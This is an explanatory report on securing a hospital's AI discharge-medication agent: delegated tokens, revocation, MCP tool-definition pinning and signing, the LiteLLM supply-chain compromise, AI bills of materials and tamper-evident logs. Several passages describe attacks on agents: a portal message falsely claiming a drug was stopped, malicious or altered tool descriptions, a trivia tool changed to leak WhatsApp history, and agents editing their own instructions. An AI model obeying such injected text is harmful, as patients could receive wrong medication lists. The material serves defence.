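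Under another standard, CIBA, the agent sends a request to the login service, which asks the doctor for approval on her phone and issues the token once she approves. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that this can keep up with agents that work without supervision. If the hospital discharges 60 patients a day and the agent requests approval four times for each, doctors will receive 240 prompts a day. NIST warns that people who see too many such prompts start to approve them without reading them. Having the pharmacist check the finished list is probably a better use of human attention than prompting a doctor before each search of the record.

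### When does a change make it a different agent?

An agent's name is useful only if it's clear what the name refers to. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the trained model, the configured agent (its instructions and tools), the running copy, and the authority that someone has delegated to it. They write that most identity weaknesses arise in the configuration, because someone can alter the instructions or misuse the tools without changing the model.

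The hospital could keep one stable name for the assistant and add a version value computed from everything that its safety committee approved:

- agent version = SHA-256(model manifest, instructions, tool list, settings)

Staff can use the name to follow the assistant's record over several years and the version to see exactly what ran on a given day. If the authorization server issues tokens only to approved versions, an agent with an unapproved change can't reach any patient's record. Not every change should block access, and the table gives one reasonable set of rules for deciding which ones should.

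| Change | Effect on identity | New approval? |
|---|---|---|
| A second copy of the agent starts | Same name and version, new certificate | No |
| The interaction checker receives its weekly drug data | Same version; the log records the data's own version | No |
| IT staff reword the instructions | New version | Yes, after a test |
| The hospital converts the model again and gets a different file | New version | Yes, after a test |
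| The agent gains a tool that places orders | New name, because its job has changed | Yes, with new permissions |
| Another company takes over running it | New name, even if every file is the same | Yes, because someone else is now responsible |

Nobody has settled these rules. In February 2026, NIST staff asked the public whether an agent's identity should be fixed or change with each task. Otsuka and colleagues describe a research proposal that puts a hash of the model's parameters and the software version into the identity, so that any change to the model invalidates the identity. As described, the hash leaves out the agent's instructions, and rewording those can alter a medication list as much as changing the model can.

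Some agents rewrite their own instructions. The nine agents in Maiti's audit ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that keeps an agent's instructions in text files the agent can edit. Their version value would change as they worked, and no committee could have approved the edited instructions. The hospital should make those files read-only for a clinical agent.

The audit also found that some agents ran version 20 of a basic software component while others ran version 22, and that the company had applied security settings to only some machines. Comparing the agents' version values would immediately show such differences if the values covered those components and settings. If the hospital rents its model, the value can identify the model only by the provider's name for that version.

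### When one agent calls another

The discharge agent might consult other agents. Suppose it asks a kidney-dosing agent whether the patient's drugs suit her kidney function, and that agent asks a laboratory-search agent for her latest creatinine, a blood test of how well the kidneys work. If each one passed on the token it had received, the laboratory agent would be able to file medication lists. Each should instead exchange its token for a narrower one:

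| Agent | May do | Until |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge agent | Read prescriptions and test results, create a list | 11:20 |
| Kidney-dosing agent | Read test results | 11:12 |
| Laboratory-search agent | Read creatinine results | 11:08 |

Security engineers call this scope attenuation. Permissions may shrink at each step but never grow:

- permissions(laboratory) ⊆ permissions(kidney) ⊆ permissions(discharge)

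A token made by OAuth token exchange can list the earlier agents inside the actor field. But under the standard, the record server must base its access decision only on the subject and the current agent, and treat the earlier agents as information only. It therefore doesn't check whether each step was legitimate.

Inside one hospital this is manageable, because a single authorization server issues all three tokens and can refuse any exchange that would widen the permissions. It becomes much harder if the kidney-dosing agent runs at an outside company with its own authorization server. Otsuka and colleagues say this is because no widely used token format carries a chain of delegations that every server can verify, and because organisations do not share a vocabulary for permissions. For example, the hospital's server might be unable to determine whether the company's "renal-basic" is narrower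 than patient/Observation.rs.

Engineers are working on both problems. An agent identity draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, combines SPIFFE, OAuth and newer tokens that preserve the original caller's identity across several steps. When Otsuka and colleagues reviewed the draft in April 2026, its security considerations section still read "TODO Security".

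The hospital can often avoid giving the outside company access to the record. The discharge agent can read the creatinine result and send the company only that number and the patient's age, weight and drug.

### Taking access away

If the vendor phones at 11:08 to report that a fault in the agent's latest version sends notes to the wrong server, the hospital can cut the agent off in several ways, which take effect at different speeds.

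- If the authorization server stops issuing tokens, the ones it has already issued remain valid until they expire, which could be 11:23.
- If staff delete the agent's SPIFFE registration, it gets no new certificate, but the current one could last almost another hour.
- If staff tell the record server to refuse the agent, the next request fails.

Staff should do the last of these first. Otherwise the longest possible delay equals the time left on the newest token:

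- longest delay = token lifetime = 15 minutes

A record server could avoid the delay by checking the token with the authorization server at every request. That adds work to each request, and if the authorization server broke down, the assistant would stop on every ward. Fixed API keys don't expire, so a forgotten key can work for years.

Access should also end when a person leaves. NIST is considering using SCIM, a standard for creating and removing accounts across many systems, to manage agents' accounts too. On Dr Lindqvist's last day, the personnel system could use SCIM to close her accounts everywhere, and no agent could then obtain a token in her name. However, SCIM can close only the accounts it is set up to manage, and in Ontario it would have missed a calendar invitation sent to a private address.

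Agents can also keep running after their owners leave. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities that found 144 for every human identity. A hospital with that ratio can't review them from memory, so each agent needs a named owner in a register and someone to take over when that owner leaves.

Revoking an agent's access doesn't bring back data it has already taken. The Ontario hospital cancelled the note-taker's invitation and asked all 65 people on the email list to delete the message. Of these, 53 confirmed that they had deleted it or never received it, and the other 12 appeared to have left the hospital. The hospital also told the former doctor to ask Otter.ai to delete the recording, but he didn't respond. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario found that the hospital should have made that request itself.

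### How far practice and standards have got

Imprivata, which sells identity and access products to hospitals, surveyed 250 health security and AI officials in 2026. Bettelheim (2026), in *Health care's emerging risk*, reports that 28% of organisations had agents in production and another 44% were testing them. In 72%, staff were deploying AI tools or agents without formal IT approval, though Gliadkovskaya (2026), in *Most health systems deploy AI tools without formal IT approval*, specifies that this happened "at least sometimes". Only 17% of respondents thought existing approaches to identity were sufficient without adaptation.

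That last answer suits a company that sells such adaptations, and many of the agents in the survey may handle billing or appointments. The figure for unapproved tools is more worrying here, because a hospital can't register an agent it doesn't know about, so an unapproved agent will probably run on somebody's own login.

NIST has not yet published a worked example of agent identity and authorization that hospitals could follow. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed in February that NIST's cybersecurity centre build one with commercial products and publish a practice guide. They listed SPIFFE, OAuth and SCIM among the standards to try, and asked the public hard questions such as how to give an agent no more access than it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do.

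Booth and colleagues listed three possible uses, office work, security and software development, none of them clinical. The discharge assistant would still fit their general design, because it runs inside an organisation that controls both the agent and the systems it uses. The Ontario note-taker would not fit, because they left external agents from untrusted sources to a possible later stage.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the listing for Galluzzo's conference talk *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), scheduled for 10 November 2026. The listing described the project as "planned", while the project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, gave its status as "Soliciting Comments". The centre had published a summary of the responses and was accepting further comments on a rolling basis.

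Some respondents wanted agents to prove more than their identity. The Box Commons' *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) argued that an agent should pass a behavioural safety certification before it may act in sensitive settings. In replies to a separate NIST request about agent security, Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found a consensus that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but are incomplete for agents.

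Experts disagree about how much is missing from current identity controls for agents. NIST attributes most of the problems to old mistakes, such as shared passwords and permanent keys, for which good standards already exist. Otsuka and colleagues reviewed about 80 sources and concluded that identity systems built for people have failed when applied to agents. They name five gaps that no current technology or regulation closes: verifying an agent's intent, keeping someone accountable through repeated delegation, protecting the integrity of an agent's identity, making governance visible and enforceable, and sustaining all of this in operation. They think engineering alone won't close these gaps.

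For the discharge assistant, NIST's argument is stronger. Otsuka and colleagues rate SPIFFE as ready for production and write that OAuth handles a single step of delegation well. One agent working for one doctor needs only that single step. Their pessimism applies to chains of agents that cross between organisations, for which neither they nor NIST can yet point to a finished standard.

### What the token cannot prevent

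Suppose an attacker sends two messages through the patient portal, and the agent reads both. In the first, the attacker tells the agent to add patient 4472's prescriptions to the draft. The agent may try, but the record server will reject the request because the token covers only patient 4471. In the second, the attacker claims that a heart specialist has stopped the patient's apixaban. If the agent accepts this claim and leaves the drug out, every check will succeed, because the right agent is acting for the right doctor on the right patient, and the token permits it to create a list.

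This is a form of the confused deputy problem, in which someone without authority tricks a program that has it. A behavioural certificate would not rule it out either, because the same model can give different answers to the same input. An agent that resisted such messages during a test might still follow one on the ward. Separate checks on the tools the agent calls can't help, because the agent used its tools correctly.

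The token does make the mistake easier to investigate. The log will show that the discharge agent created the list, so nobody will wrongly conclude that Dr Lindqvist stopped the drug. It will also show which version of the agent was running, if the hospital records the version with each token. To catch the error before the patient goes home, the hospital still needs to compare the list with the patient's active prescriptions and have a pharmacist ask why apixaban is missing.

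## How are the tools an agent calls identified and kept from changing unnoticed?

A hospital can identify a tool by its server, its name and a hash of the definition that the model reads. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way for agents to discover and call tools, supplies the name and the definition. MCP has no field for a hash or a signature, so the hospital has to add those checks. The hospital also has to check the program that runs the tool, because it can change while the definition stays the same.

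### How an agent learns about a tool

The discharge agent connects to an MCP server, which is a program that offers one or more tools. The agent requests a list, and the server returns a definition of each tool. The drug-interaction checker's definition might contain:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | check_interactions |
| Description | Checks drugs for interactions. Include every drug the patient will take after discharge. |
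| Input schema | A list of drug codes (required); a minimum severity (optional) |
| Output schema | Pairs of drugs, each with a severity and an explanation |
| Annotations | Read-only |

The agent puts these definitions into the model's input. The model uses them to choose a tool and what to send it, and the agent then calls the tool by name.

The description therefore works as part of the model's instructions. Suppose the 74-year-old patient on apixaban also takes ibuprofen at home, a combination that raises the risk of bleeding. The company rewrites the description to ask for "every drug started during this stay", while the checker's code and the model's weights stay the same. The model now sends apixaban without ibuprofen, and the checker correctly reports no interaction in the list it received.

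The Model Context Protocol specification allows a server to change its tools over time. The server should notify clients that have subscribed to change notices, but a careless or malicious server may send nothing. Each tool list also has a lifetime, after which a client can fetch it again. The lifetime is five minutes in the example in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), so an agent could receive a new tool description between one patient and the next.

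### Impostors, shared names and altered descriptions

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server includes its own name in its replies, so an impostor can use a drug company's name. The protocol's documentation for Python developers warns that this name is self-reported and unverified, and that programs should never base security decisions on it.

Two tools can have the same name even when every supplier is honest, because names only have to be unique within one server. If the record system's vendor also offers a check_interactions tool, but for food, the agent might call the wrong one. The specification advises programs that combine several servers to add a prefix to each tool's name. The hospital should choose the prefixes itself, since two servers can also report the same server name.

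A malicious tool can interfere even if the agent never calls it, because the model reads the description of every listed tool. *MCPGuard* (2025) discusses tools whose descriptions contain general rules, such as an instruction to use that tool before any other. The hospital should therefore connect the agent only to the servers it needs.

A "rug pull" is a harmful change made to a tool after a user has approved it. Standard MCP clients usually don't fetch and verify a tool's full definition again after approval (*ETDI*, 2025). As of March 2026, clients still gave no alert when a definition changed, according to *MCP-38* (2026), a list of threats to MCP systems.

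*MCPGuard* describes a case disclosed by the security company Invariant Labs, in which a tool that appeared to provide daily trivia had been modified to send the user's WhatsApp history to an attacker's phone number. The attack was possible because the tool's approval still applied after the tool changed. *MCPGuard* calls this a real-world example, but it appears to have been a researchers' demonstration.

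### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

A legitimate tool can also become dangerous through a package it depends on. LiteLLM is a Python package that lets programs send requests to models from many providers. Some agent frameworks and MCP servers install it automatically, so a hospital could be running it without choosing to.

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two harmful versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that these versions searched for passwords, access keys and cloud credentials and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

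*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) traces the attack to LiteLLM's own security scanning. LiteLLM's release system used a scanner named Trivy without pinning it to a specific version. A compromised copy of Trivy ran in the same environment as the other release steps, where it could read the permanent credentials for publishing packages. The attackers then apparently uploaded their own versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. LiteLLM found no malicious code in its main source code, so a hospital that reviewed only that code would have missed the attack.

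The company reports that the harmful versions were available for about 40 minutes. That figure may be too low, because Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* puts their discovery 69 minutes after the first upload. A hospital checking its own systems should use the longer period LiteLLM advises, 10:39 to 16:00 UTC.

Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image, which packages the program with everything it needs, were unaffected because the image used fixed versions. People were at risk if they installed LiteLLM that day without specifying a version, or if another program did so for them.

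If the interaction checker had installed a harmful version of LiteLLM, the checker's definition would have stayed the same and its hash would still have matched. The company's signature on its own code would not have helped either if the installer fetched LiteLLM separately.

A build attestation ties a package's hash to the official build and a version of the source code. The attackers bypassed the official build, so an installer that required an attestation would have rejected their files. However, the compromised scanner was running inside the release system, so a more patient attacker might have obtained a valid attestation.

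LiteLLM has since begun to separate security scans from publishing and to replace permanent credentials with short-lived ones. It also signs its container images. The company plans to wait before adopting new versions of third-party packages. A hospital that waited even one day before installing new versions of LiteLLM would have avoided the harmful ones, though this rule would also delay urgent security fixes unless staff could make exceptions.

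Keeping a tool at the same version number does not guarantee that it will behave the same way. *ProbeID* (2026) tested 18 MCP servers and had to reinstall four of them between two rounds of tests. The version numbers were unchanged, yet three more tools behaved differently afterwards. A server's version number may not fix the versions of its underlying packages, so the hospital needs to record the hash of every package it installs.

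### Which controls are available?

MCP itself covers only some of the controls a hospital would want. The table shows the status of each control in the second half of 2026, except where it gives an earlier date.

| Control | What it can detect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Server authentication | An impostor server | Web certificates are standard; the MCP specification covers authorization |
| Registry of publishers | A server published under someone else's name | An official MCP registry exists, but its records omit tool definitions |
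| Pinned hash of the definition | A changed description or schema | Open-source tools offer it; a proposal to add hashes to MCP was still open in May |
| Signed definition | A definition from someone other than the vendor | Proposals and an open-source format |
| Build attestation | A package made outside the official build | Available for ordinary software, separately from MCP |
| Signed tool call | A forged or altered call | Anthropic and Google offer signatures that they check themselves |

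### Authenticating the server and its publisher

For a server on the internet, the hospital records the company's web address and lets the agent connect only there. The server's certificate shows that it controls that address, whatever name it reports. According to the release post from Model Context Protocol (2026), the July 2026 version of MCP adds protection for the login step by requiring clients to check which authorization server sent a response and forbidding them to reuse their credentials with another one. If the checker runs on the hospital's own machine, the hospital identifies it by the hash and signature of the installed program.

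A registry can help the hospital find the right publisher. The official MCP registry requires publishers to show that they control the web domain or GitHub account in a server's name. This proves who controls the name, but not that the server is safe.

*Same Name, Different Server* (2026) reports that the whole registry, downloaded in August 2026, contained 21,643 servers with 72,606 version records. None of the records contained a tool definition, because the registry's format has no place for one. A hospital therefore can't use the registry to check whether a tool's description has changed.

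The registry holds a summary of each server, at most 100 characters long, but the model reads separate descriptions that come from the server. An unchanged summary is therefore weak evidence that the tools are unchanged. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) followed these registry records for 89 days and found that 75.2% of servers never changed their summaries.

A curated registry can also compare a tool's annotations with its source code, as *Tool annotations are becoming the risk vocabulary for agentic systems* suggests in a post from Stacklok, which sells such a service. Without that review, a tool labelled "read-only" could still delete data. The hospital can limit the damage by giving the interaction checker no access to patients' records.

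### Pinning the definition

Pinning means storing the approved value and rejecting anything else. For a tool definition, the hospital computes:

- definition hash = SHA-256(name, description, input schema, output schema, annotations)

The program must write the fields in a fixed order and layout before hashing them, as with a model's manifest. A gateway between the agent and its servers can recompute the hashes whenever it receives a new list of tools. If a tool's hash differs, the gateway withholds that tool and alerts staff. The gateway should hash each tool separately because a server may show different tools to clients with different permissions.

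The hash has to cover everything the model reads, not just what a person sees when approving the tool. In *hardened-mcp-server*, a personal learning project, jkelly-dev1 tried eight changes to tool definitions. A hash of only what the approval screen had shown detected one of them. The test did not measure how often real attackers make such changes.

Several open-source programs already do this. *mcpseal* stores the hashes in a file and blocks a tool when its description or input schema changes. Assay's *ADR 011 Tool Signing* describes separate hashes for the description and the schema, so staff can see which changed. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of defences, lists pinning among the functions of the scanner MCP-Scan.

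The SEP-1766 proposal would require MCP servers to publish a SHA-256 hash for every tool. MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026) reports that the proposal was not yet part of the specification on 1 May 2026, but that MCP Hangar had decided to implement it early. The hospital would still need its own stored hashes, because a malicious server could change a tool's description and publish a new hash to match. A related proposal, SEP-1763, would standardise the programs that inspect MCP traffic. According to WorkOS, it was still a draft in August.

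### The same call with a different result

Pinning a tool's definition does not guarantee that the same call will keep doing the same thing. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) compared two versions of GitHub's MCP server. When asked to create a code repository and given only its name, the older version made the repository public and the newer one made it private. The tool's definition also changed between those versions, but the study found releases of other software that treated the same call differently under matching definitions.

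The interaction checker could fail in the same way. Suppose the agent leaves out the optional minimum severity setting, and a new version of the checker changes the default from "moderate" to "severe". All moderate warnings would then disappear from the results. In the GitHub test, stating the choice gave the same result in both versions, so the hospital should make the agent send the minimum severity every time.

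### Signing definitions and calls

With pinning alone, a vendor's correction and an attacker's edit look the same, because both change the hash. A signature would show the hospital which definition came from the vendor. *ETDI* proposed signed tool definitions in 2025. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposes them too, along with signed messages and protection against replaying old ones, but it is an Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit, not an adopted standard. Assay's *SPEC Tool Signing v1* defines a working format, but each hospital and vendor would have to agree to use it.

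The vendor's signature should not replace the hospital's approval, because the vendor could sign the harmful change about drugs "started during this stay" in good faith. A pharmacist has to read the new text, and the hospital has to test how the model responds to it.

A signed program can also misuse the data it receives. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) describes a signed tool the team built that did its advertised job while secretly passing on confidential data. A defence from Meta limited which addresses the tool could contact, but missed the leak because the data went to a permitted address. The team's own method runs a fresh copy of the tool for each call and gives it only the data that the call's destination may see. They detected no leaks in 153 attack runs using this method. For the interaction checker, a simpler precaution is to send drug codes and any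 necessary test results without the patient's name or hospital number.

Signing tool calls helps guard against changes to the agent's requests. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined documentation from four large AI providers in May 2026. Anthropic signs parts of its model's reasoning so it can later confirm that the model produced them. Google's signatures for Gemini 3 also cover tool calls, and one version of the model rejects the next request if a required signature is missing. OpenAI checks that a call has the right structure, and Amazon's Bedrock service keeps logs, but neither signs individual calls.

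Ansari rates tool-call signing as currently deployable, but a second rater was one step more cautious. The lower rating seems reasonable because the existing signatures let the provider check its own data but don't give a hospital evidence that an outsider could verify.

The discharge assistant runs an open-weight model on the hospital's server, so no provider signs its calls. The hospital could have the agent sign them with its own key:

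- signed call = Sign(agent's key, tool's definition hash, arguments, time, random number)

The random number lets the checker reject a copy of an earlier call. The signature would show that the agent sent exactly these drugs, but not that it had included every drug the patient takes.

### What to pin, sign and retest for the interaction checker

The checker runs on the hospital's own server and receives new drug data every Monday. The hospital should pin the parts that rarely change and set rules for accepting new data, because pinning the data to one hash would block every update and the warnings would go out of date.

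| Part | Routine check | Test after a change |
|---|---|---|
| Tool definition | Pinned hash | The whole assistant, on synthetic patients |
| Program and all its packages | Pinned hashes; the company's signature; build attestations where available | The checker on unchanged data, then the whole assistant |
| Weekly drug data | The company's signature, a higher version number and a recent date | The checker's warnings before and after the update |

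The changes in the first two rows require testing the whole assistant because a new description or result format can change what the model does. A data update should change neither, so testing only the checker is usually enough.

That test can be very thorough because it doesn't involve a language model. If the hospital stocks 1,500 drugs, the number of possible pairs is:

- 1,500 × 1,499 / 2 = 1,124,250

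At one millisecond per pair, the server can check all the pairs in about 19 minutes. It runs the check on both the old and new data and shows a pharmacist only the differences. If about 40 pairs change in a normal week but 9,000 warnings disappear one Monday, the company may have reversed its severity scale by mistake, and its signature would still be valid. The hospital should hold the update and phone the company.

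Losing even a few warnings can be serious. The hospital should keep a list of dangerous drug pairs, such as methotrexate and trimethoprim, and hold any update that removes the warning for one of them. It also needs some test patients with complete records, because testing only pairs would miss the loss of a warning that depends on three drugs or on kidney function.

While an update is on hold, the checker lacks that week's new warnings. A pharmacist should therefore review the held update the same day, and the assistant should show the date of the data on every draft. The hospital also needs a limit, perhaps two weeks, after which the assistant stops using the old data.

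The interaction checker's answers should change only when its data is updated on Mondays. *ProbeID* first measured how much each tool's answers normally varied, then counted only larger changes as drift. After 24 hours, it found drift in 4 of 59 tools, but three of those were from a weather server, whose answers are supposed to change. If a short daily test of the interaction checker gives a different answer with the same data version, something else has changed, and the hospital should find out what before it relies on the next result.

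If the company runs the checker on its own computers instead, the hospital can't pin the program or its packages, but it can still pin the definition, authenticate the server and run the daily test. The contract should require the company to announce program changes in advance and include a data version in every answer. Otherwise, the hospital can't tell a normal update from an unexpected change.

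## How can a hospital trace an output and withdraw a bad component?

A hospital can trace an output back to the parts that produced it if the assistant recorded an exact identifier for each part when it wrote the output. Staff can use the same records to find the patients affected by a bad part. To withdraw the part, the hospital also has to decide what clinicians will use in the meantime.

### What an AI bill of materials contains

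An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software in an AI system. It extends the software bill of materials, which companies use to find which of their products contain a faulty package. Guidance from the G7 (2026) treats the AI entries as additions to that list, because an AI system is also software.

CycloneDX and SPDX are two common formats for a bill of materials. A CycloneDX list describes a model as one component, with its name, version, licence, documentation and links to related code or data. SPDX 3.0 has separate profiles for AI and for datasets. According to *Implementing AI Bill of Materials (AI BOM) with SPDX 3.0* (2025), SPDX lists cover algorithms, data collection methods, software frameworks, licences and compliance with standards.

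Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues (2025), in *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild*, describe how they developed the SPDX extension. They compared it with regulations and ethical standards, mapped it to six industry uses, interviewed practitioners and ran an industrial case study. This work tested whether the format can record the right facts, but it doesn't show that developers will supply them.

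No single supplier can list every component of the discharge-medication assistant. The agent's vendor doesn't know which guidelines the hospital loaded, and the model's developer doesn't know who quantized the weights. The hospital has to combine its suppliers' lists and add the components it supplied itself.

### How complete are the lists?

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, generated lists for 97,940 public models, each with more than 100 downloads. They used a free tool from OWASP, a software security foundation. The tool takes a model's name, reads the public files and model card, and writes a CycloneDX list. It then scores the list in five categories:

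- category score = points available × fields filled / fields in the category

| Category | Points available | Average share filled |
|---|---|---|
| Basic structure of the list | 20 | 100% |
| Metadata, including the model's purpose | 20 | 40% |
| Model's identity and licence | 20 | 82% |
| Model-card documentation | 30 | 20% |
| Links to outside sources | 10 | 68% |

These averages come to 57 points out of 100. The tool also deducts up to about a quarter for missing important fields, which brought the average down to 54.3. No model scored above 68.7.

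The score in the first row is not very informative, because the tool writes the basic structure itself. The weakest category covers evaluation results and known limitations, which a hospital's safety committee would most want to read. Even a high score would not show that the entries are true, because the tool only counts filled fields.

Developers can collect more of this information while they build a model. *AIGen* (2026) presents a tool that draws on the development pipeline. In early tests on eight projects, it was accurate for structured fields but less reliable at writing descriptions. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) describes another generator, kBs-aibom, which inspects running systems and marks attributes as declared, inferred or unresolved. Hospital staff could use those labels to see which entries to ask the supplier about.

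If two versions of a model are in use, even a complete AIBOM doesn't show which one wrote a particular patient's medication list. Staff need a separate record of which version produced each output.

### Tracing one draft back to its parts

The hypothetical hospital runs the assistant on two servers. On 16 September it starts to replace model file A7 with B2, a new conversion of the same original weights, updating one server before the other. The table shows five drafts from the log. A7 and B2 stand for the full hashes of the two models' manifests.

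| Draft | Patient | Written | Model file | Instructions | Guideline index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4471 | 15 September, 11:09 | A7 | 12 | 31 |
| 2 | 4502 | 16 September, 10:20 | B2 | 12 | 31 |
| 3 | 4488 | 16 September, 10:45 | A7 | 12 | 31 |
| 4 | 4519 | 17 September, 09:30 | B2 | 12 | 32 |
| 5 | 4523 | 17 September, 09:50 | "discharge-model" | 12 | 32 |

On 18 September a general practitioner phones about patient 4502, whose discharge list shows 15 mg of methotrexate every day for her arthritis. The drug is usually taken once a week, and daily doses can kill. Staff look up draft 2 and follow its identifiers.

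| What staff want to know | Identifier in the log | What they find |
|---|---|---|
| What the doctor prescribed | Prescription 640, version 1 | 15 mg once a week |
| What guidance the model read | Index 31, passages 208 and 211 | Both give a weekly dose |
| What the agent told the model to do | Instructions 12 | No change since August |
| Which model wrote the draft | B2 | The hospital converted it on 11 September from signed weights |
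| What the interaction checker returned | Data of 14 September | No interactions; it does not check doses |
| Who approved the list | A pharmacist, 16 September, 10:41 | No corrections |

The prescription and guidance were right, so the error arose when the model wrote the draft, and the pharmacist then missed it. Staff would first suspect the new model file, but a language model can also make a mistake by chance. They therefore run the same input 20 times through each file. If B2 writes "daily" 14 times and A7 never does, they have good reason to withdraw B2.

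They can run this test only if the hospital kept the old model file and the exact text the model received. A list of record numbers would not be enough, because the program that turns the records into text may have changed.

### Finding every affected patient

Staff next search the log for every draft with B2 as its model file. The search returns drafts 2 and 4. It misses draft 5 without giving an error message, because that entry contains only the name "discharge-model", which A7 and B2 share. Staff can't identify the file from the draft's time either, because one server was still running A7 that morning. Patient 4523 may be at home with the same dangerous instruction.

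Suppose that over ten days the assistant writes 600 drafts, two-thirds of them with B2, and that 12 entries lack a proper hash. If the gaps are spread evenly:

- drafts that the search misses = 12 × 2/3 = 8

Staff could easily check 12 patients by hand if they knew about the gaps. They should always run a second search, for entries with a missing or invalid identifier, and treat those patients as affected until someone rules them out. Better still, the record server could refuse any draft without a valid model hash. The authorization server's log can also fill a gap if it stores the agent's version with each token.

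The search has to cover more drafts if the fault lies further back. Had the original weights caused the error, A7 would be suspect too, and so would all five drafts. The hospital needs to connect the log to its record of how each file came about:

- affected drafts = drafts that used the bad part, or anything made from it

Some people on the resulting list may have come to no harm, because a pharmacist corrected the draft or because they don't take methotrexate. Staff can phone the patients on methotrexate first, but they should review the others too, because they don't yet know which other doses B2 gets wrong. They must also send corrections to the general practices and pharmacies that received the lists. Provenance records can show where a list went only if those systems kept the link.

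### Checking that the records fit together

Mistakes can occur between systems even when each system keeps a correct log. Oke (2026) gives three examples in *Operationalizing clinical artificial intelligence through secure FHIR pipelines*. An authorized program reads the record, but someone has changed how the system calculates the model's inputs. A server runs a model that the hospital approved for a different group of patients. A screen shows a genuine result next to the wrong hospital visit.

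Oke proposes a "zero-trust" design, in which a request gets no special trust for coming from inside the hospital's network. The example is a model that estimates a patient's risk of returning to hospital after discharge. For every score, the system links seven kinds of record:

| Record | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Identity and permission | Who asked, for what purpose, and which rule allowed it |
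| Data | The exact versions read, and the cut-off time |
| Features | The values calculated for the model, such as recent admissions, and how the system defines them |
| Model and release | The model's hash, and the approval to use it for this purpose |
| Score | The result, with links to the records above |
| Display | What appeared on the screen, for which patient and user |
| Human action | Whether the clinician accepted, disagreed or deferred, if the system captures it |

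The system checks these links before it reads data, calculates features, runs the model or displays the score. Before running the model, for instance, it confirms that the features match the model and that the approval is current. This check should stop the system from producing a score when there is a mismatch, whereas an ordinary log would help staff find the mismatch afterwards.

The design also needs an independent list of the records that should exist, because staff who looked only at the records that arrived would not notice a missing one. A completed request should leave a score and a display record, while a refused one should leave neither. For the discharge assistant, the hospital could compare the number of drafts on the record server with the number of log entries.

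Nobody has tested the complete design. In August 2026 Oke released a smaller prototype that exchanges synthetic patient records with the patient's consent. Its test cases include withdrawn consent, the wrong organisation and an altered data package. It does not calculate features, run a clinical model or record what a clinician saw, so it leaves out most of the chain in the table.

Oke proposes ways researchers could prove the idea wrong. In one test, a controller keeps a hidden record of how each score came about. Investigators then try to reconstruct a sample of scores within a fixed time, and an attempt fails if any required link is wrong. The test would compare the idea with a well-run hospital platform that keeps all its existing safeguards. Oke accepts that such a platform might do just as well, in which case the extra links would add a burden without a benefit.

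Tracing outputs puts more sensitive data in the logs and adds another service that can break down. FHIR servers also don't always keep every old version of a record. Where they don't, the hospital has to store its own copy of what the model received.

The discharge assistant has no calculated features of this kind, so the hospital would need to record the text given to the model, the agent's instructions and the guideline passages. It would also need to address malicious instructions hidden in records, which Oke leaves out because the example model does not generate text.

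### Why a model's ancestry is hard to record

In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train image generators. It recommended that developers stop distributing models trained on the dataset where feasible. Cesarano and Monperrus use the case to show why such a recall is difficult. No software connected the dataset to the models derived from it, so nobody could list the models to withdraw.

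They give several reasons why a model's ancestry is harder to represent than that of ordinary software:

- **A model can have several parents.** The fine-tuned assistant would descend from the original weights and from a million discharge records. Developers can also merge several models, or train a small model to imitate a larger one.
- **Nobody can confirm the ancestry by repeating the training.**
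- **Decisions affect which model reaches patients.** If the safety committee raises its required test score from 95% to 96%, a different candidate may win, even though nobody changed the data or the training.
- **Converted copies often keep the original's name.** A recall notice for "discharge-model" would not tell a hospital whether its quantized file was affected.
- **The information is spread across companies**, some of which have commercial or legal reasons to keep it secret.

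Cesarano and Monperrus argue that existing attestation formats suit steps with one parent and a repeatable result. They seem to overstate how much models differ in the number of parents, since ordinary programs also combine many packages. It is more serious that training can't be repeated, because the developer's own record is then the only full account of it.

Cesarano and Monperrus propose signed statements that let a company disclose a few facts about a model's ancestry without revealing the rest. A developer could confirm, for example, that it did not use a recalled dataset. Companies would still need a common format and a reason to take part. Cesarano and Monperrus expect that regulation or contracts will have to provide that reason.

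### Who could rewrite the log?

After a serious error, someone might want to change the log. An administrator who installed B2 without approval could replace "B2" with "A7" in draft 2. A hash chain makes this detectable by including the previous value in each new one:

- value 1 = SHA-256(entry 1)
- value n = SHA-256(entry n, value n − 1)

If the administrator changes draft 2, the values for drafts 2 to 5 no longer match. The administrator could recalculate them all, so every hour the hospital should send the latest value to an outsider, such as an auditor or another hospital. The outsider needs only the 32-byte value and sees no patient data.

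Signing each entry separately would not give the same protection because, as Kainan and Hershman point out about their own signed records, a signature reveals editing but does not prevent deletion. Removing an entry from the middle of a hash chain breaks the sequence, but an administrator could still remove the newest entries before the next hourly value goes out.

Some researchers propose a blockchain instead, in which several parties keep copies of the log and agree on each addition. *Blockchain-Enabled Trust and Compliance for Clinical AI* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, describes a system that keeps medical images in ordinary storage and puts hashes of consent rules, access events and processing records on the blockchain. The hospital could then show that a particular model, input and consent rule belonged to a given result.

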